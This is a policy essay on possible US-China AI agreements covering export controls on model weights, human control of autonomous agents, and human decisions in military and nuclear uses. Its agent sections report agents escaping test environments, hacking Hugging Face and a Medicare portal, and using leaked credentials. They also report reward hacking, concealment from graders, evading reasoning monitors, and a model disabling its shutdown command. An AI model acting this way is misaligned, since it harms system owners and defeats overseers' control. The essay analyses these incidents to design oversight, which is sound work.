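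In July MacCarthy reported that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He thought Chinese leaders feared American attacks on their systems, just as Americans feared Chinese attacks on theirs. Chinese authorities had also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying they had security flaws that allowed American surveillance.

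The draft rules that Beijing published on 16 October only partly support this. They would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI, including language models, agents and chip designs. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the restricted items would include the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. A model could meet the thresholds by having at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max do, or by ranking among the world's top 10 on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Running such a model abroad would count as an export.

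Accounts of the draft differ on whether the size test applies only to models trained on sensitive data. The Straits Times links the test to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* describes two separate rules, a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and a milder restriction on very large or world-leading models. If KSL is right, the milder rule would cover many more models than the Straits Times account suggests.

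The draft would not apply to open-source technology already in the public domain, and other exports involving open-source AI would have simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. Its treatment of a new model's first publication matters most. If a developer needs a licence to publish, even an automatic one, officials will have a convenient point at which to stop the release. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), said that export control does not usually mean a ban, but that the requirement to register exports would apply immediately. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries were to issue a final version afterwards.

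China is building the legal means to hold back its strongest models, but the draft rules do not order companies to stop releasing them openly. The commerce ministry says the rules are meant to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, which Washington also says it wants. The rules would also serve commercial purposes. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society, a former American trade negotiator, told The National that the rules showed how fragile the trade truce was and that she expected Washington to respond with its own restrictions.

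The draft is useful for an agreement because it already names model weights as something the state may control. But its threshold of 2 trillion parameters would be a poor one to copy, because a developer could avoid it by building a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

### Three possible clauses

The mildest clause would set a minimum standard for models that stay closed. In all three clauses, a "covered model" is one that has crossed a capability threshold in the agreed tests.

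> Each party will require anyone under its authority who holds the weights of an unpublished covered model, however obtained, to protect them against criminals, terrorists and insiders, and to report any loss to that party's government within three days.

Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal, as described by The Decoder, would require developers to protect their weights and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Fifteen days is too long when weights are stolen, because the thief could pass on copies within hours.

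Intelligence agencies would resist the words "however obtained", and companies would object to the cost. Some American officials might not want Chinese models to become harder to study. Beijing would probably refuse a standard copied from RAND's detailed lists, which rely on American government rules. The clause therefore describes the attackers to defend against and lets each country choose its defences. The clause would have failed if a covered model appeared for sale online and its developer had never reported a loss.

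A stronger version would add a condition for publishing weights.

> A developer may publish the weights of a covered model only after its government has tested the model with its safeguards removed, and at least 90 days after the makers of widely used software have received warning of the flaws the model can find.

This would be easy to check, because anyone can see when a model is published and the other side could test it. The delay would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because Chinese companies publish more of their best models and compete partly by releasing them quickly. Many American start-ups would object too, along with open-source advocates who reject any binding limit. American politicians who want Chinese models off government devices might complain that an official test made the models look safe. The 90 days would help with software flaws but not with biological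 threats, because a vaccine would take much longer.

The strictest clause would forbid publication altogether.

> Neither party will allow anyone under its authority to publish the weights of a model above the higher capability threshold, or to give copies to anyone outside a list of approved holders.

Without the reference to approved holders, a company could "license" the weights to thousands of customers and deny that it had published them. Chinese developers would oppose the rule most strongly, since openness has won them users around the world. Beijing also values open models as a way to weaken the effect of American chip controls. Scholars at Fudan University have argued that Anthropic's safety narrative strengthens its own market position, and they could object similarly to a rule that favoured companies whose models were already closed. American open-source developers might sue on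 free-speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code, but it is uncertain whether courts would treat weights the same way.

The ban would also leave developers in other countries free to publish. If a French company released an equally capable model, the ban would still bind American and Chinese companies but would no longer keep the ability from anyone. The two governments could review the threshold every six months and raise it when equivalent models were public or defenders had caught up.

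## Keeping people in control of autonomous agents

Even if a company guards its model's weights perfectly, it can still lose control of what the model does. An autonomous agent may work for hours with a computer and an internet connection and take steps that nobody asked for. In 2026, agents from several companies took such steps on other people's systems. The US and Chinese governments both say that humans must stay in control of AI, but neither has told the other what a company would have to do to comply. A clause on civilian agents could specify those requirements.

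### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known case began when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. Some safeguards were off, and the test computers were not supposed to have internet access. According to a technical report from OpenAI, agents got out on 8 July through a shared service that supplied the computers with software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems. Lim and Kok put the number of agents at 700. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its tests until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

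The agents were trying to cheat. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents were also more likely to look for a way around their limits when they worked for longer. Developers could therefore easily reduce the danger by removing impossible tasks from their tests, but that would not help when a customer unknowingly sets an impossible task.

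Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Xiao cites the case as an argument for cooperation and credits the Chinese model with helping to contain the agents, though Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis. Even so, an American company needed a Chinese model to investigate an American accident. Developers could avoid a repeat by giving approved investigators versions of their models that do not refuse such work.

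An agent can start hacking even when its task doesn't involve hacking. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get data from one agency, then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the portal's operator on 10 September. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI's review found no sign that it had reached patient records, according to The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*.

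Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had also probed three other sites for weaknesses, again during ordinary searches for data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that two attempts apparently failed, and that in the third the agents got around the site's defences to fetch a file that was already public. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

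The reports about Chinese agents describe less damage. Researchers told Reuters that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AISI (Reuters report in The Tribune, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that American security companies have also said Kimi models found ways to get online when they shouldn't have.

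In October a research group called Swarmchasers reported that agents running on computers it linked to Tencent Cloud had repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. The requests were for details such as which entrances people use at parks and zoos. When Amap blocked routine requests, the agents tried other methods, including using access keys they found in published software. Most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed, and Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defences.

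Tencent replied that the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models, that its Hunyuan models were not involved, and that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that this appears to be the first such admission by a major Chinese company. The list of Chinese incidents may be shorter partly because laboratories do not report them all. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Chinese laboratories were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

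### How often agents cheat

Incident reports can't show how often agents misbehave, because most companies disclose only the incidents they find and choose to publish. On 1 December, Gray Swan, an American AI security company, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks (Gray Swan, 2026). One of them tests each model in 25 scenarios and records how often it reward hacks, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work.

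| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Models from both the US and China did poorly, and two of the worst results came from American companies whose models are closed. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also does private work for AI developers.

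Even the best rate is high for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's argument that the rate should be very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. Suppose an agent has 100 such opportunities in a day and its choices are independent. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1%, it is more than 98%.

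The rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, Gemini 75% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The two benchmarks roughly agree on which developers do well, but a clause setting a maximum rate would mean little unless it named the test. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. Its real cheating rate could therefore be higher than 0.8%.

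An outsider can also take over an honest agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Gray Swan ran up to 15 such attacks against each model. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google had the best result on this test but one of the worst for cheating, so a regulator would need to look at both measures.

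### Five parts of human control

Human control of a civilian agent can mean at least five things that a regulator could check.

| What the operator must have | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may reach | Run a harmless program in the agent's place and see whether it can connect to a forbidden address |
| Approval before irreversible acts | Pick completed acts at random and ask who approved each one, when, and with what information |
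| A record of what the agent did | Have an agent carry out a known series of actions and look for all of them in the log |
| The power to stop it and undo its work | Order a stop without warning, time it, and have the operator restore a damaged system |
| A named person who answers for it | Telephone that person at night and see whether they can stop the agent |

The limits have to cover indirect routes to the internet. OpenAI's test computers had no direct internet connection in July, so they would have complied with a rule that banned only direct connections. The company now bars its riskiest tests from reaching the internet by any route, but lets them use a controlled store of web content, and puts two independent barriers around them. The agents also used passwords and keys that strangers had left exposed online, so the rule should forbid an agent to use any credential that its operator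 did not give it.

A fixed list of permitted sites would not work for an agent that searches the web, since it may need pages that nobody thought to list. But a rule that an agent must stop when a system refuses it access would have covered the Australian and Tencent cases and Transluce's three examples. In each, a site refused the agent or returned an error, and the agent looked for another way in. A regulator could test compliance by setting up a website that refuses the agent access and watching what the agent does next.

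Irreversible acts include deleting the only copy of a file, sending money and giving someone new permissions on a computer system. Contacting the authorities is also irreversible, because police cannot recover the time they spend on a false tip. An Anthropic agent submitted a false tip about a homicide this year, according to The Indian Express. The two governments could agree on a short common list of such acts and let each regulator add to it.

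The record has to come from a system that the agent can't change, because agents' accounts of their own conduct are unreliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something. CyberScoop reports that AISI found models failing to acknowledge that they had cheated. When a user challenged them, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their output to fool automated graders, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

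Logs are of little use unless someone reads them. OpenAI has been using its own models to review about 50 petabytes of old records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not emailed the agency. The operator's records are more important because victims may not be able to detect these incidents themselves.

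Stopping an agent is hard when a company runs many copies. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but found another copy running on 29 July. The agent may also interfere with the shutdown. Fangcun AI, a Chinese testing company, reported in October that a small DeepSeek model was clearly safer than earlier ones. In some tests, however, the model had no clear instructions on how to respond to a shutdown, and it disabled the shutdown command when it learned that it was about to be switched off. The shutdown switch should therefore be on a separate system that the agent cannot reach. With an open-weight model, only the operator can use the switch.

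Undoing the damage takes longer still. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and had to rebuild whole systems. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Some harm is permanent, because nobody can make an intruder return copied data. Being able to undo damage is a useful second defence, but an operator should not rely on it in place of limits or approval.

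The named person should work for whoever runs the agent. In the Tencent case, one company ran the agents, others had built the models and a third party owned the website. Only the operator could have stopped the agents promptly. The named person also needs to know what the agent is doing. In early July, OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know how much the company's agents were communicating with each other, although an internal team had seen some of this in May.

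### Why nobody can approve every step

The strictest reading of "human control" is that a person approves everything an agent does. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and someone spends 30 seconds on each:

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

The company would need more than ten people, each working eight hours without a break, to supervise one day's actions. Approving the actions in the log that Hugging Face analysed would have taken about 142 hours. Thirty seconds is also too short to understand an unfamiliar program. A reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless requests will probably approve the next one without reading it, so the company would pay for the reviews and still miss the dangerous action.

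A person can properly review a few serious actions. If 20 of the 10,000 actions are on the agreed list and a person spends five minutes on each, the review takes an hour and 40 minutes. Automatic monitors would have to watch the other 9,980.

Requiring a person's approval only for listed acts has a serious weakness, because harm can build up from unlisted steps. On 12 May an OpenAI agent that could not find a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. No sensible list would include leaving a note. But other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents later used the same method to share stolen credentials. An agent can also describe a serious act in harmless terms, so the approver should see the command and what it will change as well as the agent's explanation.

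### What automatic monitoring misses

In automatic monitoring, a second AI model typically reads an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and blocks suspicious steps or alerts a person. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company made that estimate already knowing what to look for. There is some evidence from a later case. Kwon told the Australian hearing that real-time monitoring had let the company notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

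When dangerous actions are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily actions are dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff will receive nine real alarms and about 100 false ones, and the monitor will miss one dangerous action. At five minutes an alarm, checking them all takes about nine hours. If the company cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, staff will receive about 19 alarms, roughly half of them real. A regulator should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate as well as the share of dangerous actions caught, and could measure both by planting actions known to be dangerous or harmless.

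Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, but according to the document that thezvi quotes, it is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and it is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. Monitors should look at what an agent does to files, accounts and networks, whatever its written reasoning suggests.

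People can still make the wrong decision after a monitor has worked. On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test. The agents then caused an outage on 4 July, and the company took the affected service offline on 5 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got out again on 8 July.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. The new rule is much better than leaving the decision to whoever is on duty, but a fast agent can do a lot in an hour. If the actions in Hugging Face's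 log were spread evenly over three days, the agents took about 240 an hour. For the most serious alarms, such as an agent leaving its test environment, the system should pause the agent before people investigate.

### Chinese and American rules

China has gone further than the United States in writing rules for agents, although Trump told CBS in November that "China has no guardrails". In May, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, users are to know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and to keep the final say. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's misconduct.

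China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first. Until the standard is ready, the policy is hard to enforce, because a developer can "improve" its ability to block misconduct and still block it poorly. China prefers security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants.

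The May policy's promise to users also doesn't cover the worst known incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so there was no customer to have the final say. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

No US federal rule sets out how a company must supervise its agents. The voluntary order of 2 June concerns access to models before release. Computer crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, but prosecutors would struggle to prove intent if an agent broke in without being told to.

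California comes closer with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that markedly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied health statistics from a portal would probably count as neither. The federal government has also tried to weaken such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that threatened to withhold $42 billion in broadband funding from states whose AI rules his administration considered too restrictive, and California's were among the targets, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 148*. American negotiators could hardly present state law to China as a national commitment.

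In practice, American control of agents depends mainly on companies' promises. OpenAI's promises after July are more specific than China's policy, but the company can change them whenever it likes.

| Part of control | China's May 2026 policy | OpenAI's promises since July |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reach | Guard against system vulnerabilities | Approved connections only, with extra isolation for high-risk work |
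| Approval | Users keep the final decision | In its coding tool, an optional second model reviews risky steps and blocks them or asks the user |
| Records | Users learn what the agent decided by itself | Monitors read reasoning and actions, with the aim of covering every model that has tools |
| Stopping and undoing | Discover, intervene, block and recover | Pause unless staff can show that an alarm is false; faster shutdown tools in development |

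Neither column includes a named person who answers for each agent.

The Australian government plans to create a regulator that would oversee security controls throughout an AI system's development and use, evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Infobae points out that the government's announcement does not define what it means for a model to go out of control. A US-China agreement would have to define this too.

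### Giving "human control" some content

A sceptic could say that the US and China agree on human control only because the phrase commits them to nothing. Neither Xi's "under human control" nor Bessent's "firmly in command" would require any company to change what it does.

The events at OpenAI support the sceptic. If a treaty had required human control in June, OpenAI could have argued that humans were in control throughout, because people had designed the test, a person received the warning on 27 June, and people decided to let the agents continue. A government that wanted to protect the company could have agreed.

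The phrase still has some use because it gives officials permission to discuss the details. Xi went a little further in Shanghai in July, when he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI told AFP that binding agreements on specific standards might be hard to reach soon, and expected more progress from researchers comparing their methods. The leaders could therefore keep the general phrase in a declaration and have officials write the requirements in an annex. In the possible text below, "covered model" means the same as in the clauses on weights.

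> Each party will require anyone under its authority who runs an agent based on a covered model, including in training and tests, to:
>
> 1. keep the agent within written limits, whether it connects directly or through another service, and make it stop when a system refuses it access;
> 2. get a named person's approval before the agent takes any action on the agreed list of irreversible actions;
> 3. keep a record of the agent's actions for two years where the agent cannot alter it;
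> 4. pause the agent at once if it leaves its limits, and within 30 minutes of any other serious alarm unless the named person has recorded why the alarm is false; and
> 5. show the national regulator twice a year that they can stop every copy of the agent they run and restore the systems those copies use.

Under this text, OpenAI would have had to pause its agents in late May, when an internal team saw one of them reach the internet without permission. It would have had to pause again on 27 June unless the named person could explain in writing why the warning was false. Staff concluded that the activity came from a hacking test. That explanation would not have been enough, because it confirmed that the warning was real.

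Companies would object to the cost, and rightly point out that an agent that stops at every refusal will finish fewer tasks, and that some websites refuse visitors by mistake. A developer could let the agent ask its user for help, which would annoy customers but keep the decision with a person. Start-ups that run open-weight models would find the twice-yearly demonstrations a burden, and might be allowed simpler ones if their agents can access only the start-ups' own systems.

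Trump's officials would probably see the text as the kind of regulation they have opposed at the state level, although it requires little that OpenAI hasn't already promised. Beijing might find it easier to accept, since the fourth and fifth points make its own policy of blocking and recovery measurable. The first point would be harder for it to accept, because Chinese companies would have to apply the limits to internal tests that they now seldom discuss in public.

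The annex could fail unnoticed if operators met its requirements only on paper. A named person might approve 400 irreversible actions in an hour, or close every alarm with the same sentence. The operator's own records would show both, so the regulator should ask for the time spent on each approval and the written reasons, as well as the totals.

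## Human decisions in military and nuclear uses of AI

The American and Chinese presidents have reached two understandings on military AI. In Lima in November 2024, they agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Both governments published the Lima understanding, but the source for the Shenzhen one is Bessent's interview with CNBC.

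### The nuclear decision

The American and Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting are almost identical. The leaders affirm the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). They also call for prudence in developing military AI in general, but so vaguely that almost any programme would comply.

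The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. An AI system could read satellite data, report that missiles are on their way and recommend launching before they land. A president with perhaps ten minutes to respond might accept the recommendation. A human would have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but all the president's information about the attack would have come from the AI system.

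In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Petrov judged warnings and had no say in launching weapons, so the Lima wording would allow a government to replace an officer in his role with software.

American policy already goes further than the Lima statement. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. A drafter could use those words to extend the agreement to warning and launch. Equipment could also be designed to support the rule. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes proposals for one-way links, which would let intelligence data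 reach a command centre but keep software on the sending network from reaching the launch equipment.

### Talks with Russia before the Shenzhen summit

In the weeks before the summit, Chinese, Russian and American officials discussed a joint commitment on AI in nuclear command, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. The officials considered rules against automated decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Russia was wary of formal limits that could reduce its military freedom of action. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, said China saw progress on nuclear questions as a way to steady its relations with the United States. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the three countries were in contact about a meeting, but the details come from unnamed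 sources.

The declaration that the three leaders adopted on 19 November does not mention AI. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without setting a date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It is unclear who dropped the AI commitment, or whether the officials ever had an agreed draft. The United States and China had already accepted the principle in Lima, so including it would mainly have added Russia's agreement.

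China has long resisted nuclear arms control with the United States because its arsenal is much smaller. It held consultations with Washington in November 2023 but later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. A rule on AI should be easier for Beijing to accept than a limit on missiles, because China would not have to give up any weapons or disclose how many it has. But nuclear powers seem reluctant to accept other countries' wording. Pravda.Ru reports that none of them supported a December 2025 United Nations resolution on human control of nuclear command and that they objected to its vague language.

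### What the Shenzhen understanding leaves open

In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for human control of AI in general, not of military operations in particular. The American government had not published a readout by 20 November, the day of Bessent's interview, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

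| Words | Loosest reading | Strictest reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Major" (Bessent) | An invasion or a long campaign | Any attack that could start a war |
| "Military operation" (Bessent) | Attacks with missiles, ships and aircraft | Cyberattacks too, including those by intelligence agencies |
| "Launched" (Bessent) | A person starts the operation and AI runs the rest | A person approves every later attack |
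| "Involved" (Bessent) | A commander switched the system on | A person chose the target |
| "Under human control" (Xi) | Somebody can switch the system off | A person makes each decision |

On the loosest reading, neither country would have to change anything. Bessent's broadest statement was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would also allow the AI to make the decision, as long as a person took some part.

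The size of an attack is also a poor guide to its importance. A drone sinking one Chinese frigate could bring the two countries closer to war than a month of reconnaissance flights. A clause could instead list the targets that always require a human decision.

An American scholar and a Chinese scholar have each proposed keeping humans in control of certain cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they don't use the phrase for different levels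 of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, which came out of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

### Deciding, vetoing and supervising

A person can control a weapon by deciding on each shot, by being able to veto it, or by supervising a system that fires by itself. These forms of control differ greatly in, for example, a warship's defence against missiles.

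A missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the horizon until it is close. With a radar *h* metres above the water and a missile *m* metres above it, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance of roughly

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres.

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would hit the ship 92 seconds later, and one flying at 900 metres a second would take 31 seconds. Suppose the ship's computer needs 10 seconds to identify the threat and the crew must fire at least 15 seconds before impact. An officer then has 67 seconds to respond to the slower missile and 6 seconds for the faster one.

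| The officer's role | If the officer does nothing | Slower missile: 67 seconds | Faster missile: 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | The ship does not fire | Time to try a radio call and check for civilian aircraft | Time to press a button, but hardly to check anything |
| Can veto | The ship fires | Time to spot a mistake and cancel | The officer can cancel only by reacting almost at once |
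| Supervises | The ship fires at everything that meets its rules | The officer watches and can switch the system off | The officer probably learns of a mistake after the shot |

If eight slower missiles arrive together, the officer has about eight seconds to decide on each. Navies therefore have automatic modes for such attacks, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give them up. A captain who turned on the automatic mode that morning was "involved" in every shot, so all three arrangements would satisfy Bessent's words even if defending a ship counted as a major operation.

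When an AI system recommends a strike on a building, there is usually more time to check than in last-minute defence. An officer can look at recent pictures, ask who is inside and wait. An agreement can therefore require a human decision for planned attacks while allowing human supervision instead for last-minute defence.

### Why people defer to machines

Giving someone the right to decide does not ensure that they will use their own judgment. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people carried out a simulated flight task with or without a computer that gave advice. Those with the computer showed what psychologists call automation bias. They missed problems that the computer did not report, and followed its wrong advice when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

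People are more likely to defer to a machine's advice under time pressure because checking it takes time. An officer may also expect more blame for overruling a machine that was right than for obeying one that was wrong. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

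In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was diving towards them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The case weakens the claim that human decisions are always safer. It also suggests that officers need time and a clear display as well as the authority to decide.

### American policy

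The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against very fast or very large attacks need no such approval.

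The word "appropriate" gives the department wide discretion. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department should update its definitions because people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In early June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in September, and it is unclear whether a new directive has taken effect.

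In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine on choosing military targets. Bloomberg later obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reproduces Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages are in a chapter on the future. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", though "critical" is as open to interpretation as Bessent's "major". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI's output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*.

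On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. An interim effort called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command and test new systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command is about a year away. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Agincourt's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the work by early December.

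Hegseth says he wants to buy and adapt weapons faster, which doesn't by itself remove people from decisions. But he also wants large numbers of cheap autonomous systems. The armed forces could not easily give each of thousands of drones its own operator, and an enemy could jam the radio links. The more drones the armed forces use at once, the more likely they are to settle for supervising them instead of controlling each one.

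Congress could write stricter rules into law. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and its companion, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither bill had passed when Frudd reported on the Shenzhen understanding in November.

### Chinese policy

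In 2018 Chinese diplomats said that China would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all these features to be unacceptable, almost no weapons would qualify, because few armed forces would want one they could not switch off. The ship's defence would be acceptable even in automatic mode, since the officer can stop it. China's position therefore sounds stricter than the American directive, which contains no ban, but it would probably restrict few weapons that anyone plans to build.

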